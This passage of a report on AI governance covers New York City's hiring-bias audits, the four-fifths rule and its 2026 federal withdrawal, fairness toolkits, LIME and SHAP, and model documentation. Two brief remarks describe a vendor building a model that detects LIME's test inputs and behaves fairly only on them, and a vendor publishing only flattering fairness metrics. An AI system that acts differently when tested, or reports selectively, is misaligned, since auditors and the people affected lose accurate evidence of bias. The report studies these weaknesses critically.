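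Auditors must calculate ratios for men and women, for each racial or ethnic group, and for every combination of the two. With seven racial and ethnic categories, that makes fourteen combined groups, some of them very small. The smallest groups are the most likely to have an unusually high rate by chance, and the auditor then compares every other group with that rate. To limit this, the department lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, as long as they explain why and still publish the group's size and rate. Auditors would still have to include the ratio for a group of 20 in a sample of 1,000 applicants.

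The employer must post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their rates and the impact ratios. It must also tell applicants that it uses such a tool. The city does not require a significance test, a validation study, or any figures on age or disability. It also sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although federal, state and city discrimination laws still apply.

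### What employers published

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the audits as a job seeker would, about five months after enforcement began. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Some may have emailed their notices or put their audits on pages the students never found. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, where outsiders can count the employers who comply but not those who don't. They conclude that nobody can tell from the published information whether the law has reduced discrimination.

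Nearly all the audits reported ratios above 0.8. This is weak evidence that hiring software is fair, because employers with worse results had good reason not to publish. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help whoever brought it. No federal agency had promised to protect employers who revealed a problem through a city audit. Like the vendor in Burnat and Davidson's model, such an employer may gain by producing less evidence.

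The results also suggest how a rule of thumb can become a pass mark without any lawmaker choosing one. The city asks only for the number, but employers' lawyers and the vendors who want to sell to those employers know what 0.8 means under the federal Guidelines. Wright and colleagues describe a strong incentive to aim for the threshold to avoid scrutiny.

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. This is unsurprising, since applicants rejected by a program seldom know it exists.

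For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in the audits. The interviewees described great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors, and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The paper also reports that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered themselves exempt. Sixteen interviews can't show how common each problem was, but they help explain why the students found so few reports.

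An auditor who struggles to get even basic hiring records is unlikely to obtain the data for a validation study, which might include how well the people hired later performed. The required calculation needs only a list of applicants with their sex, race and result, so it suits an auditor with poor access. Hardly any employer published an audit before Local Law 144, so there is little basis for saying that the law displaced a better kind of audit.

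### The federal withdrawal of 2026

President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and the EEOC then moved to close its investigations of such complaints. The Justice Department's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), issued by its Office of Legal Counsel on 9 June, concluded that the Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects regardless of an employer's likely intent. It argued that such liability pressures employers to make decisions by race to keep their numbers even.

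The opinion redefines a disparate-impact claim as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination. An employer would need to show only that its practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and tests and background checks would be presumed to be job-related. The Office of Legal Counsel was particularly critical of validation. It counted 34 "essential" documentation items for one type of study, 19 for another and 25 for a third, and called the burden far greater than Title VII requires.

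The objection is to the legal consequences of a disparity, not to how the impact ratio is calculated. The opinion accepts that statistics can still help prove intentional discrimination. It does not bind the courts, but federal agencies generally follow such opinions.

Several agencies held their own copies of the Guidelines or referred to them in their regulations, so withdrawing them took more than one decision.

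| Agency | Planned or completed change | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management | Remove references from federal hiring rules | In effect since 31 July |
| Department of Labor | Rescind the copy that applied to federal contractors | In effect since 26 October |
| EEOC | Rescind the interpretive guidelines, including the four-fifths rule | Planned for November; no sign of a published final rule |
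| EEOC | Rescind the related record-keeping duties | Still needs public comment and a final rule |

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) acted first, saying it was bringing its regulations into line with the Justice Department's opinion. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, federal agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed selection procedures, and the change has little practical effect on private employers. Crowell's *OFCCP Completes Overhaul of Federal Contractor Compliance Framework* describes the larger repeal that included the Labor Department's change. The repealed rules were issued under a presidential order on federal contractors that Trump had revoked in 2025. HR Daily Advisor wrote that the repeal eliminated the only regulations containing the Guidelines, but the EEOC had its own copy.

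That copy matters most to private employers. In its regulatory agenda, the EEOC set a target of November 2026 for a final rule that would take effect in January 2027. It had sent the rescission to the White House for review by late October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but does not appear to have issued the rule by early December. It seems likely to do so eventually, since its enforcement priorities through 2029 include a crackdown on disparate-impact theories, according to HR Dive.

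### Legal risk after the guidelines

The EEOC cannot repeal Title VII. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that workers and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims once the Guidelines are gone, and employers can still defend themselves by showing business necessity. Employers would, however, lose an officially approved way to prove that defence. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders consider the Justice Department's opinion a risk to employers. An employer that relied on it could face a court that reads the statute differently.

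State laws add to the risk. California's employment regulations have long incorporated the Uniform Guidelines by reference, so the four-fifths rule may remain relevant there even if the EEOC deletes it. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, but it doesn't prescribe a ratio. A company that hires in several states will probably find it easier to keep one set of records for all of them.

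Vendors have their own reasons to keep checking for bias. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued a large supplier of hiring software, alleging that its screening tools disadvantaged older people, among others. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age discrimination out of its opinion. New York City's audit doesn't cover age either, so a vendor could publish excellent impact ratios under Local Law 144 and learn nothing about the kind of age bias alleged in *Mobley*.

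The National Law Review article advises employers not to dismantle their compliance systems, partly because a later administration could reverse the policy and force them to rebuild. Employment lawyers earn money from such systems, so they are not neutral, but the reasoning is sound. If records cost little to keep and would be expensive or impossible to reconstruct, an employer should keep them while the policy is uncertain, even if it expects never to need them. Continued record-keeping after June 2026 is therefore poor evidence of inertia.

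The article also recommends doing the analysis under attorney-client privilege, which generally lets a company keep communications with its lawyers out of court. If employers follow this advice, they may calculate impact ratios as often as before but publish fewer of them. Researchers would then find it harder to tell whether employers had stopped using the measure or only stopped publishing it.

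Nobody seems to have surveyed vendors or auditors since June about which measures they now use. In New York City the law gives them little choice, because the department wrote the impact ratio into its own rules. Those rules do not depend on the federal Guidelines, so the city's audits could continue unchanged if the EEOC deleted the four-fifths rule.

Local Law 144 does borrow one thing by reference, its list of racial, ethnic and sex categories, which comes from the EEO-1, a federal form on which larger employers report the make-up of their workforce. The EEOC plans to abolish that form as well, and the city may then have to write its own list or argue that the old one still applies. Copying caused the problem with the password rules, but here the copied formula is safe and the reference could become outdated.

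### Why auditors report the bare ratio

Employers still measure disparities because of legal risk, but that doesn't justify reporting the ratio in an audit without any measure of uncertainty. A significance test is at least as useful in court and takes almost no work to add. Employers in New York City already have to publish the number of applicants and the selection rate for each group, which is enough to calculate the standard error in a spreadsheet.

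This makes lock-in through switching costs an unlikely explanation. A typist needed weeks of practice to change keyboards, but an auditor could add a column to a table and keep the old ratio for comparison. Familiarity does reinforce the ratio, since everyone from the vendor to the judge recognises 0.8. But the simplest explanation is that auditors stop at the ratio because the city requires nothing more and employers see no benefit in paying for more. The department could probably fix this part of the problem by amending its rules.

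Replacing the above-median scoring rate would be somewhat harder, because the auditor would need to know the score at which each employer actually rejects people, and this can change from job to job. An employer might have to keep better records, and a vendor that now commissions one audit for many customers might need several. This extra work is modest compared with the harm from a bad hiring system used on hundreds of thousands of people.

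The 2026 changes could do the most harm to validation. The original Guidelines paired a cheap screening ratio with an expensive validation study, and investigators used the ratio mainly to decide when to demand the study. Local Law 144 copied the ratio but not the validation requirement. If the EEOC completes its rescission, its rules will no longer include instructions for validation, while New York City will still require the ratio. Courts may still expect validation, as the National Law Review article points out, because its principles rest on decades of research and Supreme Court decisions. If they don't, an employer could have a current, independently audited impact ratio for a program that nobody has ever checked against job performance.

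## Fairness and explanation methods built into governance software

New York City's auditors use the impact ratio for hiring, the purpose federal agencies chose it for. But free software libraries also include the calculation, so anyone can apply it to any set of decisions. A bank in Singapore, for example, can run it on loan applications.

The function needs only two lists, one recording the decision about each person as 1 or 0 and the other recording each person's group. The lists don't show whether the decisions concern jobs, loans or hospital beds, so the software can't warn a user who applies the function outside employment. The 1978 Guidelines include caveats about small samples and unusual applicants, but a programmer who copies one line of code will probably never read them.

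### What the toolkits compute

IBM developed AI Fairness 360, one of the best-known toolkits, and gave it to the Linux Foundation's AI branch in 2020. According to its entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, *IBM AI Fairness 360*, the toolkit has over 70 fairness measures and ten methods for reducing bias. Endemann (2024) points out in *AI Fairness 360 (AIF360)* that many of these need only a model's predictions and the correct answers, which makes them easy to adapt to other kinds of model. Fairlearn, a rival toolkit, began at Microsoft.

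Both toolkits can test for *demographic parity*, which requires the same selection rate in every group. If Ŷ = 1 means that the program selects a person and A is the person's group, then

Pr[Ŷ = 1 | A = a] must be the same for every group a.

Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* gives two ways to measure a departure from this: the highest group's rate minus the lowest, or the lowest divided by the highest. The second is another name for the worst-off group's impact ratio.

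*Equalised odds* also takes account of the correct answer, Y, which might be 1 for a qualified applicant and 0 for an unqualified one. It requires that

Equalized odds requires that Pr[Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y] be the same for every group a, both when y = 1 and when y = 0.

Qualified people must have the same chance of selection whatever their group, and the same must hold among unqualified people. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified.

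| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Women selected | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Qualified men selected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Qualified women selected | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Unqualified men selected | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Unqualified women selected | 0 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

Program 1 makes no mistakes and satisfies equalised odds, but it selects men and women at different rates, with an impact ratio of 0.67. Program 2 satisfies demographic parity, but it rejects ten qualified men and selects ten unqualified women.

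Better engineering can't remove this conflict. A group's selection rate is *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*, where *p* is the share of the group that is qualified, *t* is the selection rate for qualified people and *f* is the rate for unqualified people. If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, as equalised odds requires, the gap between their selection rates is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × (*t* − *f*).

The gap disappears only if both groups are equally qualified or if the program selects unqualified people as readily as qualified ones.

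Program 1's apparent advantage in the table depends on knowing who is qualified. In practice, the "correct answers" often come from managers' past ratings. If those managers underrated women, a program that copied their ratings perfectly would satisfy equalised odds and repeat the mistake. Demographic parity doesn't depend on the ratings, which is a good reason to report it as well. Even with a toolkit of 70 measures, somebody has to decide which problem matters more in each setting. A vendor can also use the toolkit to calculate many measures and publish the most flattering.

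### From hiring guideline to repair algorithm

*Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), written for the nonprofit research group World Privacy Forum, traces the four-fifths rule in much of this software to a 2015 research paper. The 2015 paper defined disparate impact by the 80 percent threshold and proposed a way to "repair" data that failed it. Two later tools, the BlackBoxAuditing library and the "Disparate Impact Remover" in AI Fairness 360, use that work.

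The repair changes the data so that each group has the same distribution of values. If the median man scores 70 on a test and the median woman scores 60, a full repair gives both the same score, and does the same at every other rank. People keep their order within their group, but their new scores depend partly on their sex. In American hiring, this could violate the 1991 ban on adjusting test scores by race or sex.

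Some developers warn their users about the four-fifths rule. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* calls use of the rule a "very common misuse", but only users who read the manual will see such a warning.

### How LIME and SHAP explain a decision

Governance software also includes methods meant to explain why a model made a decision. The two most popular, LIME and SHAP, work with almost any model because they only require changing its inputs and recording its output.

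LIME, a method introduced in 2016, explains one case at a time. Suppose a hiring program gives an applicant a low score. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, perhaps with an extra year of experience or a lower test result, and runs the program on all of them. It then fits a simple formula to the scores, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. If the formula adds four points for each year of experience and one for each test mark, the applicant learns roughly how the program scores very similar applicants. A very different applicant may need a different formula. Because LIME alters the copies at random, a second run on the same applicant can produce a different explanation.

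SHAP, which became popular from about 2017, divides a program's score among its inputs, using an idea Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 for sharing out a team's winnings. Suppose a program scores applicants using only a test result and years of experience. The average applicant scores 50, and Maria scores 80. Based on her test result alone, her expected score would be 60, and based on her experience alone, it would be 50.

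- If SHAP adds the test result first, the test result contributes 10 points and experience contributes the other 20.
- If it adds experience first, experience contributes nothing and the test result contributes 30.

SHAP averages over the possible orders, so the test result gets 20 points and experience gets 10. These add up to the 30 points by which Maria beat the average. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations, so the software usually has to estimate the averages.

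The model can't run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other applicants. This can create impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years of experience, and the model's scores for them affect the explanation. *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring* similarly notes that SHAP values always add up to the model's output but depend on an assumption about the inputs.

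Both methods can help a developer find mistakes. If SHAP shows that a postcode took 15 points off an applicant's score, the developer should find out why. But neither method can show that a whole system is fair. A hiring program that never receives the applicant's sex will have no SHAP value for sex, even if it penalises career breaks that mostly women take. SHAP would report the penalty for career breaks, but a person would still have to recognise it as discrimination. A dishonest vendor might also write a program that detects LIME's artificial copies and gives unbiased results for them.

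People often misread the results too. Kaye and Dixon cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP could not accurately describe what its values meant. Some trusted SHAP because it was popular.

### The World Privacy Forum's review

In 2023, Kaye and Dixon examined more than 30 documents and software packages, mostly from governments and international bodies, to find out how far these methods had spread into official guidance. They kept 18 that met their definition of an AI governance tool, which covered anything that helps to map, measure or manage AI risks in practice. These included questionnaires from Canada and Ghana and software from Singapore.

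Seven of the 18 tools reviewed (39 percent) mentioned, recommended or included at least one of SHAP, LIME and fairness measures built on the four-fifths rule.

| Publisher | What Kaye and Dixon found |
|---|---|
| Chile's procurement agency | LIME |
| Inter-American Development Bank | Shapley values |
| India's NITI Aayog, a government think tank | SHAP and LIME |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore | Four-fifths rule, two fairness toolkits, SHAP and LIME |
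| Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority | AI Fairness 360 and SHAP |
| US Government Accountability Office | AI Fairness 360 |
| OECD | 15 catalogue entries |

Six of the seven therefore referred to SHAP, LIME or the Shapley values behind SHAP. In their text, Kaye and Dixon attribute all six to national governments, but their table shows four from national governments, one from the development bank and one from the OECD.

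Only one of the 18 tools, Veritas, named the four-fifths rule directly. The Monetary Authority of Singapore developed Veritas with banks and technology companies as a method for checking fairness in financial services. A guideline for American employers thus became a possible test for Singaporean lenders. According to The Edge Singapore, the Authority also worked with the software companies IBM and SAS to integrate the Veritas toolkit for their financial customers. Kaye told the IAPP's news service that the researchers did not know how much the rule affected the tool's results (Andrews, in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*).

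The 39 percent figure is good evidence that the methods had spread but weak evidence that official tools were giving wrong answers, because a tool counted if it merely mentioned one of the methods. The US Government Accountability Office had only named AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance that agencies might consider, and most of that toolkit's measures are unrelated to the four-fifths rule. An earlier Veritas document had warned that SHAP and LIME could themselves introduce bias. Kaye and Dixon did not test whether any of the tools had led to a worse decision.

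### What publishers changed afterwards

Karine Perset, the OECD official in charge of AI governance, told Andrews she agreed with the review's concerns. She said the OECD could not vet every tool but was working on a way for people to report problems. The OECD's catalogue still listed AI Fairness 360 in December 2025 and SHAP in February 2026. The SHAP entry describes it as "theoretically sound" and reports more than 18,000 citations.

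Popularity also determines which software is automatically added to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. According to the catalogue, a program searches the code-sharing site GitHub for projects in the top tenth by bookmarks and copies. ChatGPT fills in some of the description, and people review it later. Each new user makes a tool slightly more likely to be listed, and the listing helps the next user find it. Arthur's model describes this kind of reinforcement, although nobody seems to have measured how many users the catalogue brings in.

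In September 2026 the system added an explanation toolkit called explainX. The OECD's *explainX/explainx* gives it an AI-generated "Validation Score" of 4 out of 5, apparently based on its developers' own descriptions. The entry has no reports from users, and a notice at the bottom of the page warns that the OECD has not vetted the tool. Vendors can benefit from ignoring such notices. Holistic AI, which sells bias audits for New York City's law, announced that the OECD had "accepted" its products, which it called "approved".

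Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) created AI Verify, a free testing toolkit that a foundation now maintains. Kaye told Justin Hendrix in an interview that AI Verify had at some point included IBM's Disparate Impact Remover (Hendrix, 2024, *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*). The fairness measures in the AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* all compare how often a model is right or wrong about each group, and none compares selection rates. This may be an improvement, but nothing indicates that the review prompted it.

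SHAP is still in version 2.0, and AI Verify Foundation's user guide *provide test args* requires a SHAP test for the summary report on a classification model. The guide recommends running the test on 100 cases because more would take longer. A fault that affects one case in a hundred would be missing from a sample of that size more than a third of the time.

There is no clear record that any of the seven publishers corrected its tool because of the review. Some moved on to newer guidance. The Monetary Authority of Singapore finished the Veritas toolkit in 2023 and issued broader AI risk guidelines on 7 October 2026, which also cover generative AI and agents (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*). Some regulators are still learning how the older methods work. In February 2026, a group within the association of US insurance regulators heard a talk by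 Raymond Sheh about how to interpret SHAP and what to use instead (Sheh, 2026, *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*).

### Tests for language models and agents

Testers can still calculate a selection rate for a language model that answers "interview" or "reject", but for one that writes career advice, they first have to decide what to measure in the text, such as the salary it recommends asking for. AI Verify's older toolkit only handles tabular data and images, and IMDA wrote separate guidance for language models. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, an earlier version of that guidance covered four risks, which did not include biased decisions.

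IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) added that risk in January and describes two kinds of test. A *parity test* compares results across groups, much like the older measures. A *perturbation test* changes a chosen attribute, such as the applicant's sex, and checks whether the answer changes. Testers also call this a *matched-pair test* because the two cases in each pair differ only in that attribute.

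Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 CVs twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. The model recommends both versions of 400 CVs, neither version of 510, only the man's version of 60, and only the woman's version of 30. The selection rates are 46 percent for the man's name and 43 percent for the woman's, a ratio of 0.93, which passes the four-fifths rule. An ordinary comparison of the two rates finds a gap of 1.35 standard errors, which could easily be luck. But if the name made no difference, the 90 CVs with different answers should split about evenly, and chance would produce a split as uneven as 60 to 30 only about twice in a thousand tries. Comparing matched pairs reveals the bias because both versions of each CV show the same ability.

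Matched pairs can miss bias too, since changing the name on a CV leaves the career breaks, schools and hobbies unchanged. A model could treat the two names identically and still reject far more women because of their career breaks. A name may also suggest age or social class. The tester therefore needs to compare groups as well, preferably with evidence of who can do the job.

IMDA recommends standard test questions for some risks, such as harmful content, but not for biased decisions, because each use has its own definition of fairness and its own legitimate reasons for treating people differently. Without a standard set, each company has more work to do, but companies are not all given another fixed target like the 0.8 fairness threshold.

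Agents are harder to test because they take many steps. An agent that handles refunds might make the same decision for two customers but ask one for far more documents. A tester could run matched customers through the whole process and compare their refunds, the number of requests and the delays. IMDA leaves agents to future work. AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* lists a separate framework for managing the risks of agents, updated with case studies in May 2026.

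AI agents can also run the older tests. Tessl's *fairlearn-fairness* is a set of instructions that tells an agent how to use Fairlearn when an auditor or a law requires evidence about groups. Its examples of such laws include the GDPR and the EU's AI Act. Developers can now produce a fairness figure without calling the function themselves or reading Fairlearn's warning about the four-fifths rule.

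### Whether the tools reduce harm

Few governance tools come with published evidence that they work. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 226 tools from the research literature and found that only 82, or 36 percent, had any kind of validation. The reviewers counted real-world pilots as validation, but also tests of whether the code ran and case studies of imaginary organisations. The share of tools with evidence that they reduce harm to real people must be smaller, but the review does not give it. Of the 82 validated tools, 78 percent addressed the work of developers, and only about 10 percent addressed the communities that AI systems affect.

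An outcome study would provide better evidence. A large employer could introduce a fairness toolkit in a randomly chosen half of its offices and keep the old procedure in the rest. After a year, researchers could compare how many qualified applicants each half rejected, perhaps by giving a sample of the rejected applicants an independent skills test. This would cost much more than running a function, and the result might embarrass the employer.

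Defenders of the toolkits can fairly say that most organisations would otherwise measure nothing. A small bank with no statistician can run Fairlearn in an afternoon. If it finds that it approves loans for one group at 40 percent of the rate for another, it has good reason to investigate, even though the four-fifths rule was never meant for loans. Kaye herself told Hendrix that the existence of so many governance tools was "really positive".

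This defence is persuasive when companies investigate bad results. It is much weaker when they treat a good result as a reason to stop investigating, because a large, real disparity can exist despite a ratio of 0.9, and a discriminatory model can produce a tidy SHAP chart. Whether the same function helps or misleads can therefore depend on how a company uses it.

The software itself creates little lock-in, because developers can add a new measure to a library without removing the old one, and users can run both. A fixed report template is more restrictive. A company that prefers another explanation method can use it alongside AI Verify, but must still run SHAP to complete the summary report until the foundation changes the template.

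## Model cards, technical files and other documentation formats

Most AI documentation templates let developers choose their own tests, unlike AI Verify's summary report, which requires a SHAP run. Two of the most widely copied templates, the *model card* and the *datasheet*, began as research proposals in 2018. A model card describes a trained model. A datasheet describes a dataset, and the word "datasheets" was in European law by 2024.

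### Two proposals from 2018

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) is modelled on the sheet of operating characteristics and test results that comes with every electronic component. Its questions for dataset creators fall into seven groups that roughly follow the life of a dataset: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. Under composition, for example, creators explain what is missing from the data and whether anyone could identify individual people in it.

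"Datasheets for Datasets" proposed questions for dataset creators to think about before collecting any data. The answers were meant to give users enough information to choose a suitable dataset, so the questions were worded to discourage a simple yes or no. The paper also warned that a datasheet was not a checklist, that software should not fill it in automatically, and that it could not prove what a dataset contained.

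Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a record of one or two pages to accompany each model. Researchers had recently found that commercial face-recognition software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women, which nothing in the products' documentation would have told a buyer. The card has nine sections:

1. Model details, such as the developer, date, version and licence
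2. Intended use, including uses the model is unsuitable for
3. Factors that might affect performance, such as groups of people, cameras or lighting
4. Metrics, with the reasons for choosing them
5. Evaluation data
6. Training data, if the developer can reveal it
7. Quantitative analyses, with results for each group and for combinations of groups
8. Ethical considerations
9. Caveats and recommendations

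Mitchell and colleagues hoped that buyers would use model cards to compare models, and that people harmed by a model could use them to seek a remedy. They expected developers to adapt the sections to each model.

### The European forms

*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) proposed merging model cards with the requirements of the EU's draft AI Act. The Act as adopted made much of their content compulsory for *high-risk* systems, such as hiring software. Developers of these systems must prepare a technical file, whose contents are listed in *Annex IV*. The file covers most of what a model card does, including limitations and accuracy for particular groups, and calls for "datasheets" on the training data. It must also contain signed test reports, cybersecurity measures, a record of later changes and a plan for monitoring the system after sale. The EU has postponed these duties to 2027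 and 2028, so there is little practice to study yet.

The duties for *general-purpose* models, such as those behind chatbots, began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. *Annex XI* lists what a developer must be ready to show the authorities, and *Annex XII* lists what it must tell companies that build products on its model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) combines both lists in an optional Model Documentation Form. Crosses beside each field show who may see the answer. The form recommends a length for many answers, such as 20 words on the model's architecture and 400 on its training.

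Developers must also publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a six-page template with sections on the model, its data sources and how the developer processed the data. The template is meant mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, so it contains little about safety.

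| Information | Datasheets and model cards | Annex IV | Model Documentation Form | Training-content template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sources of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in most detail |
| Test results by group | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Known limitations | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Computing power and energy | For collecting data | Computing power | Both | No |
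| Changes after release | New version | Yes, with monitoring | New version | New version |
| Identity of the exact model | Version | Version | File fingerprint or web address | Name |
| Readers | Public | Authorities and official assessors | Authorities on request; customers see part | Public |

The most important omission is that the Model Documentation Form has no field for test results or known limitations, although the main purpose of the model card was to report results for different groups of people. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires a developer's technical file to include evaluation results, and requires the developer to give customers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. A developer could therefore complete every field in the form and still not meet these requirements.

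The Code partly makes up for this. Customers can ask for further information, which the developer should normally provide within 14 days, and a separate safety chapter covers testing of the most capable models. The Code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. But a small developer will probably work from the form and may never compare it with the Article.

### How developers fill in the documents

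The largest study of model cards looked at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, found that 32,111 of the site's 74,970 models had a card in October 2022. Models with cards made up 43 percent of the total but accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads. The researchers then ran an automated keyword search on the cards to see which sections developers had filled in.

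| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had built a model and left out how well it worked. Even the evaluation sections tended to give a single overall score, without the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues wanted. In a more recent sample of 100 Hugging Face cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in over 90 percent, but a discussion of how to interpret the model's behaviour in only about 20 percent. Reporting of metrics may have improved, but the sample may be too small to represent the whole site.

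Of the 639 model cards that covered environmental impact, 542 contained standard text from two automatic model-building programs, AutoNLP and AutoTrain. Gebru and colleagues had opposed automating datasheets because creators would no longer have to do the thinking themselves. That concern hardly matters for a carbon estimate, since a program can measure electricity use better than a developer can remember it. A program that inserted a standard paragraph about limitations would be much less useful.

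Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards change what users do. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models with little or no documentation, taking about 40 minutes for each. The team compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the change with downloads of 92 similar models. In one batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29 percent, with no significant change in the comparison group. In the other batch of 26, downloads rose by about 2 percent, as they did in the comparison group, possibly because the American Thanksgiving holiday reduced activity. These results are too mixed to show a reliable effect. Downloads are a strange measure of a safety document, since a good warning should lead some people not to download the model.

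Few model cards mention the EU's AI Act. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched 4.2 million Hugging Face cards in September 2026 and found 1,394 with relevant references to the Act, or about one in 3,000. Of these, 81 percent contained a statement about compliance or responsibility, typically a sentence or a paragraph long. Some owners claimed to comply without explaining how, and others passed responsibility to the model's users. One owner claimed an exemption based on a computing threshold that appears only in the European Commission's non-binding guidelines.

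The other developers did not necessarily break the law. Many models on the site are probably too specialised to count as general-purpose, the Act exempts many open models from most of the paperwork, and a developer can document a model without naming the Act. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues want Hugging Face to provide templates and automated checks. These would probably produce many more completed cards, but the site's default wording could then determine what most developers write, much as Shopify's default set the minimum password length for thousands of shops.

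In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched in January 2026 for summaries completed using the training-content template. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The duty to publish them had applied to new models for five months, but fines would not be possible for another seven. They did find four summaries from smaller developers, and a similar document that Microsoft did not present as one.

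They scored the five documents on 242 points. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss family of models, scored highest, with 93 percent for transparency. Microsoft's document got 33 percent. It left out whole sections and answered one question about training data by saying that the company follows all relevant laws on personal information. The scores measure how well a developer completed the template, so a developer with little to disclose can do well. Bria AI scored 87 percent partly because it used only licensed data, and the template calls for few details about such data.

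*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public bodies, scored 39 models on 21 documentation questions drawn from the Act. The average score was 64 percent, and Apertus again came first. Its developers had designed it with the Act in mind, which suggests that developers can meet the requirements if they plan for them.

Large AI companies may be becoming less open overall. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average was about 40, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Much of the drop may come from new indicators and newly added companies, but some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its computing power and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did best, perhaps because business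 customers ask for documentation before they buy.

These studies measured completed fields, published facts or downloads, not harm. A developer could improve on all three measures without making its model safer, much as in Burnat and Davidson's model of proxy compliance. To find out whether cards reduce harm, a platform could add detailed cards to a random selection of models and check whether people became less likely to use those models for purposes the cards warned against.

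### When the system changes after the card

An engineer can check a capacitor's datasheet by measuring the capacitor, which doesn't change after the sale. People who use a model over the internet can't check its card this way, and the company can keep changing the system around the model. Suppose a company publishes a card for a customer-service agent in January. In February it rewrites the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. In March it lets the agent issue refunds, and in April it loosens a filter that blocks harmful answers. The model itself has not changed, and every number on the card may still be correct for January's agent, but the card no longer describes the agent that customers are using.

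Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined whether outsiders could detect such a mismatch at nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published safety measurements, and all nine gave their models dated or numbered names. But only Anthropic specified which exact version it had evaluated, using a name that customers could request. No company let outsiders confirm that the model answering a request was the one in the published evaluation.

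A name can stay the same while the model behind it changes, as when DeepSeek used "deepseek-chat" for a succession of models across ten documented releases in nineteen months. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 gave results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but did not explain how these names corresponded to "gpt-5-2025-08-07", a version customers could request.

One person did the scoring, although a colleague checked the evidence. The study covers only public information, so the companies may have much better records internally. The EU's Model Documentation Form could give regulators some of those records, because it has a field for proof of a model's identity. The suggested proof is a *hash* (a short code calculated from a file that changes if anything in the file does) for a model that customers download, and the web address for an online service. The address is much weaker proof,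 since a company can replace the model without changing it.

### A 200-page system card

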